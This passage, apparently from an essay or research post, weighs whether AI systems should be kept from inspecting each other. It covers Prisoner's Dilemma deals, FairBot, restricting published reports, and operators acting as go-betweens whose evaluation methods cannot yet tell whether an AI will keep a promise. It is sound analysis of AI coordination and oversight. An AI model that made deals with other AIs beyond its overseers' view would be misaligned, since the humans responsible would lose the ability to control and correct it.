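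This design would also prevent some honest deals. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a version of FairBot with only partial information can be exploited, because its opponent may not be one of the programs it expected. A cautious AI would therefore refuse more deals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two AIs that can't trust each other get 1 point each instead of 2, so they lose 2 points in total for every honest deal they miss. If nine in ten of the prevented deals would have been honest, preventing the tenth means losing 18 points, which is worthwhile only if that deal would have done people more harm than that. Companies that let their AIs inspect each other would keep those points, so the competition that Dai describes would push them away from this design unless regulators imposed it on everyone.

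The design also conflicts with public scrutiny. AIs can read whatever people publish, including a detailed report on how B makes decisions, so the operators would have to keep such reports away from A. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be open, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. A compromise would be to publish the methods and general conclusions and restrict the details that would help one AI predict another. Outsiders would then be in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted assessment.

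The operators could recover some of the lost deals by acting as go-betweens. They would inspect B, tell A whether B was likely to keep the agreement, and enforce the split themselves. A would then benefit if people could read B well, and B would benefit from being readable to them. Neither would have this incentive if the two systems could inspect each other directly. But the operators can only vouch for what they can establish, and with the methods that METR reviewed in October 2026, they could tell A little about whether B would keep a promise once B was able to break it.
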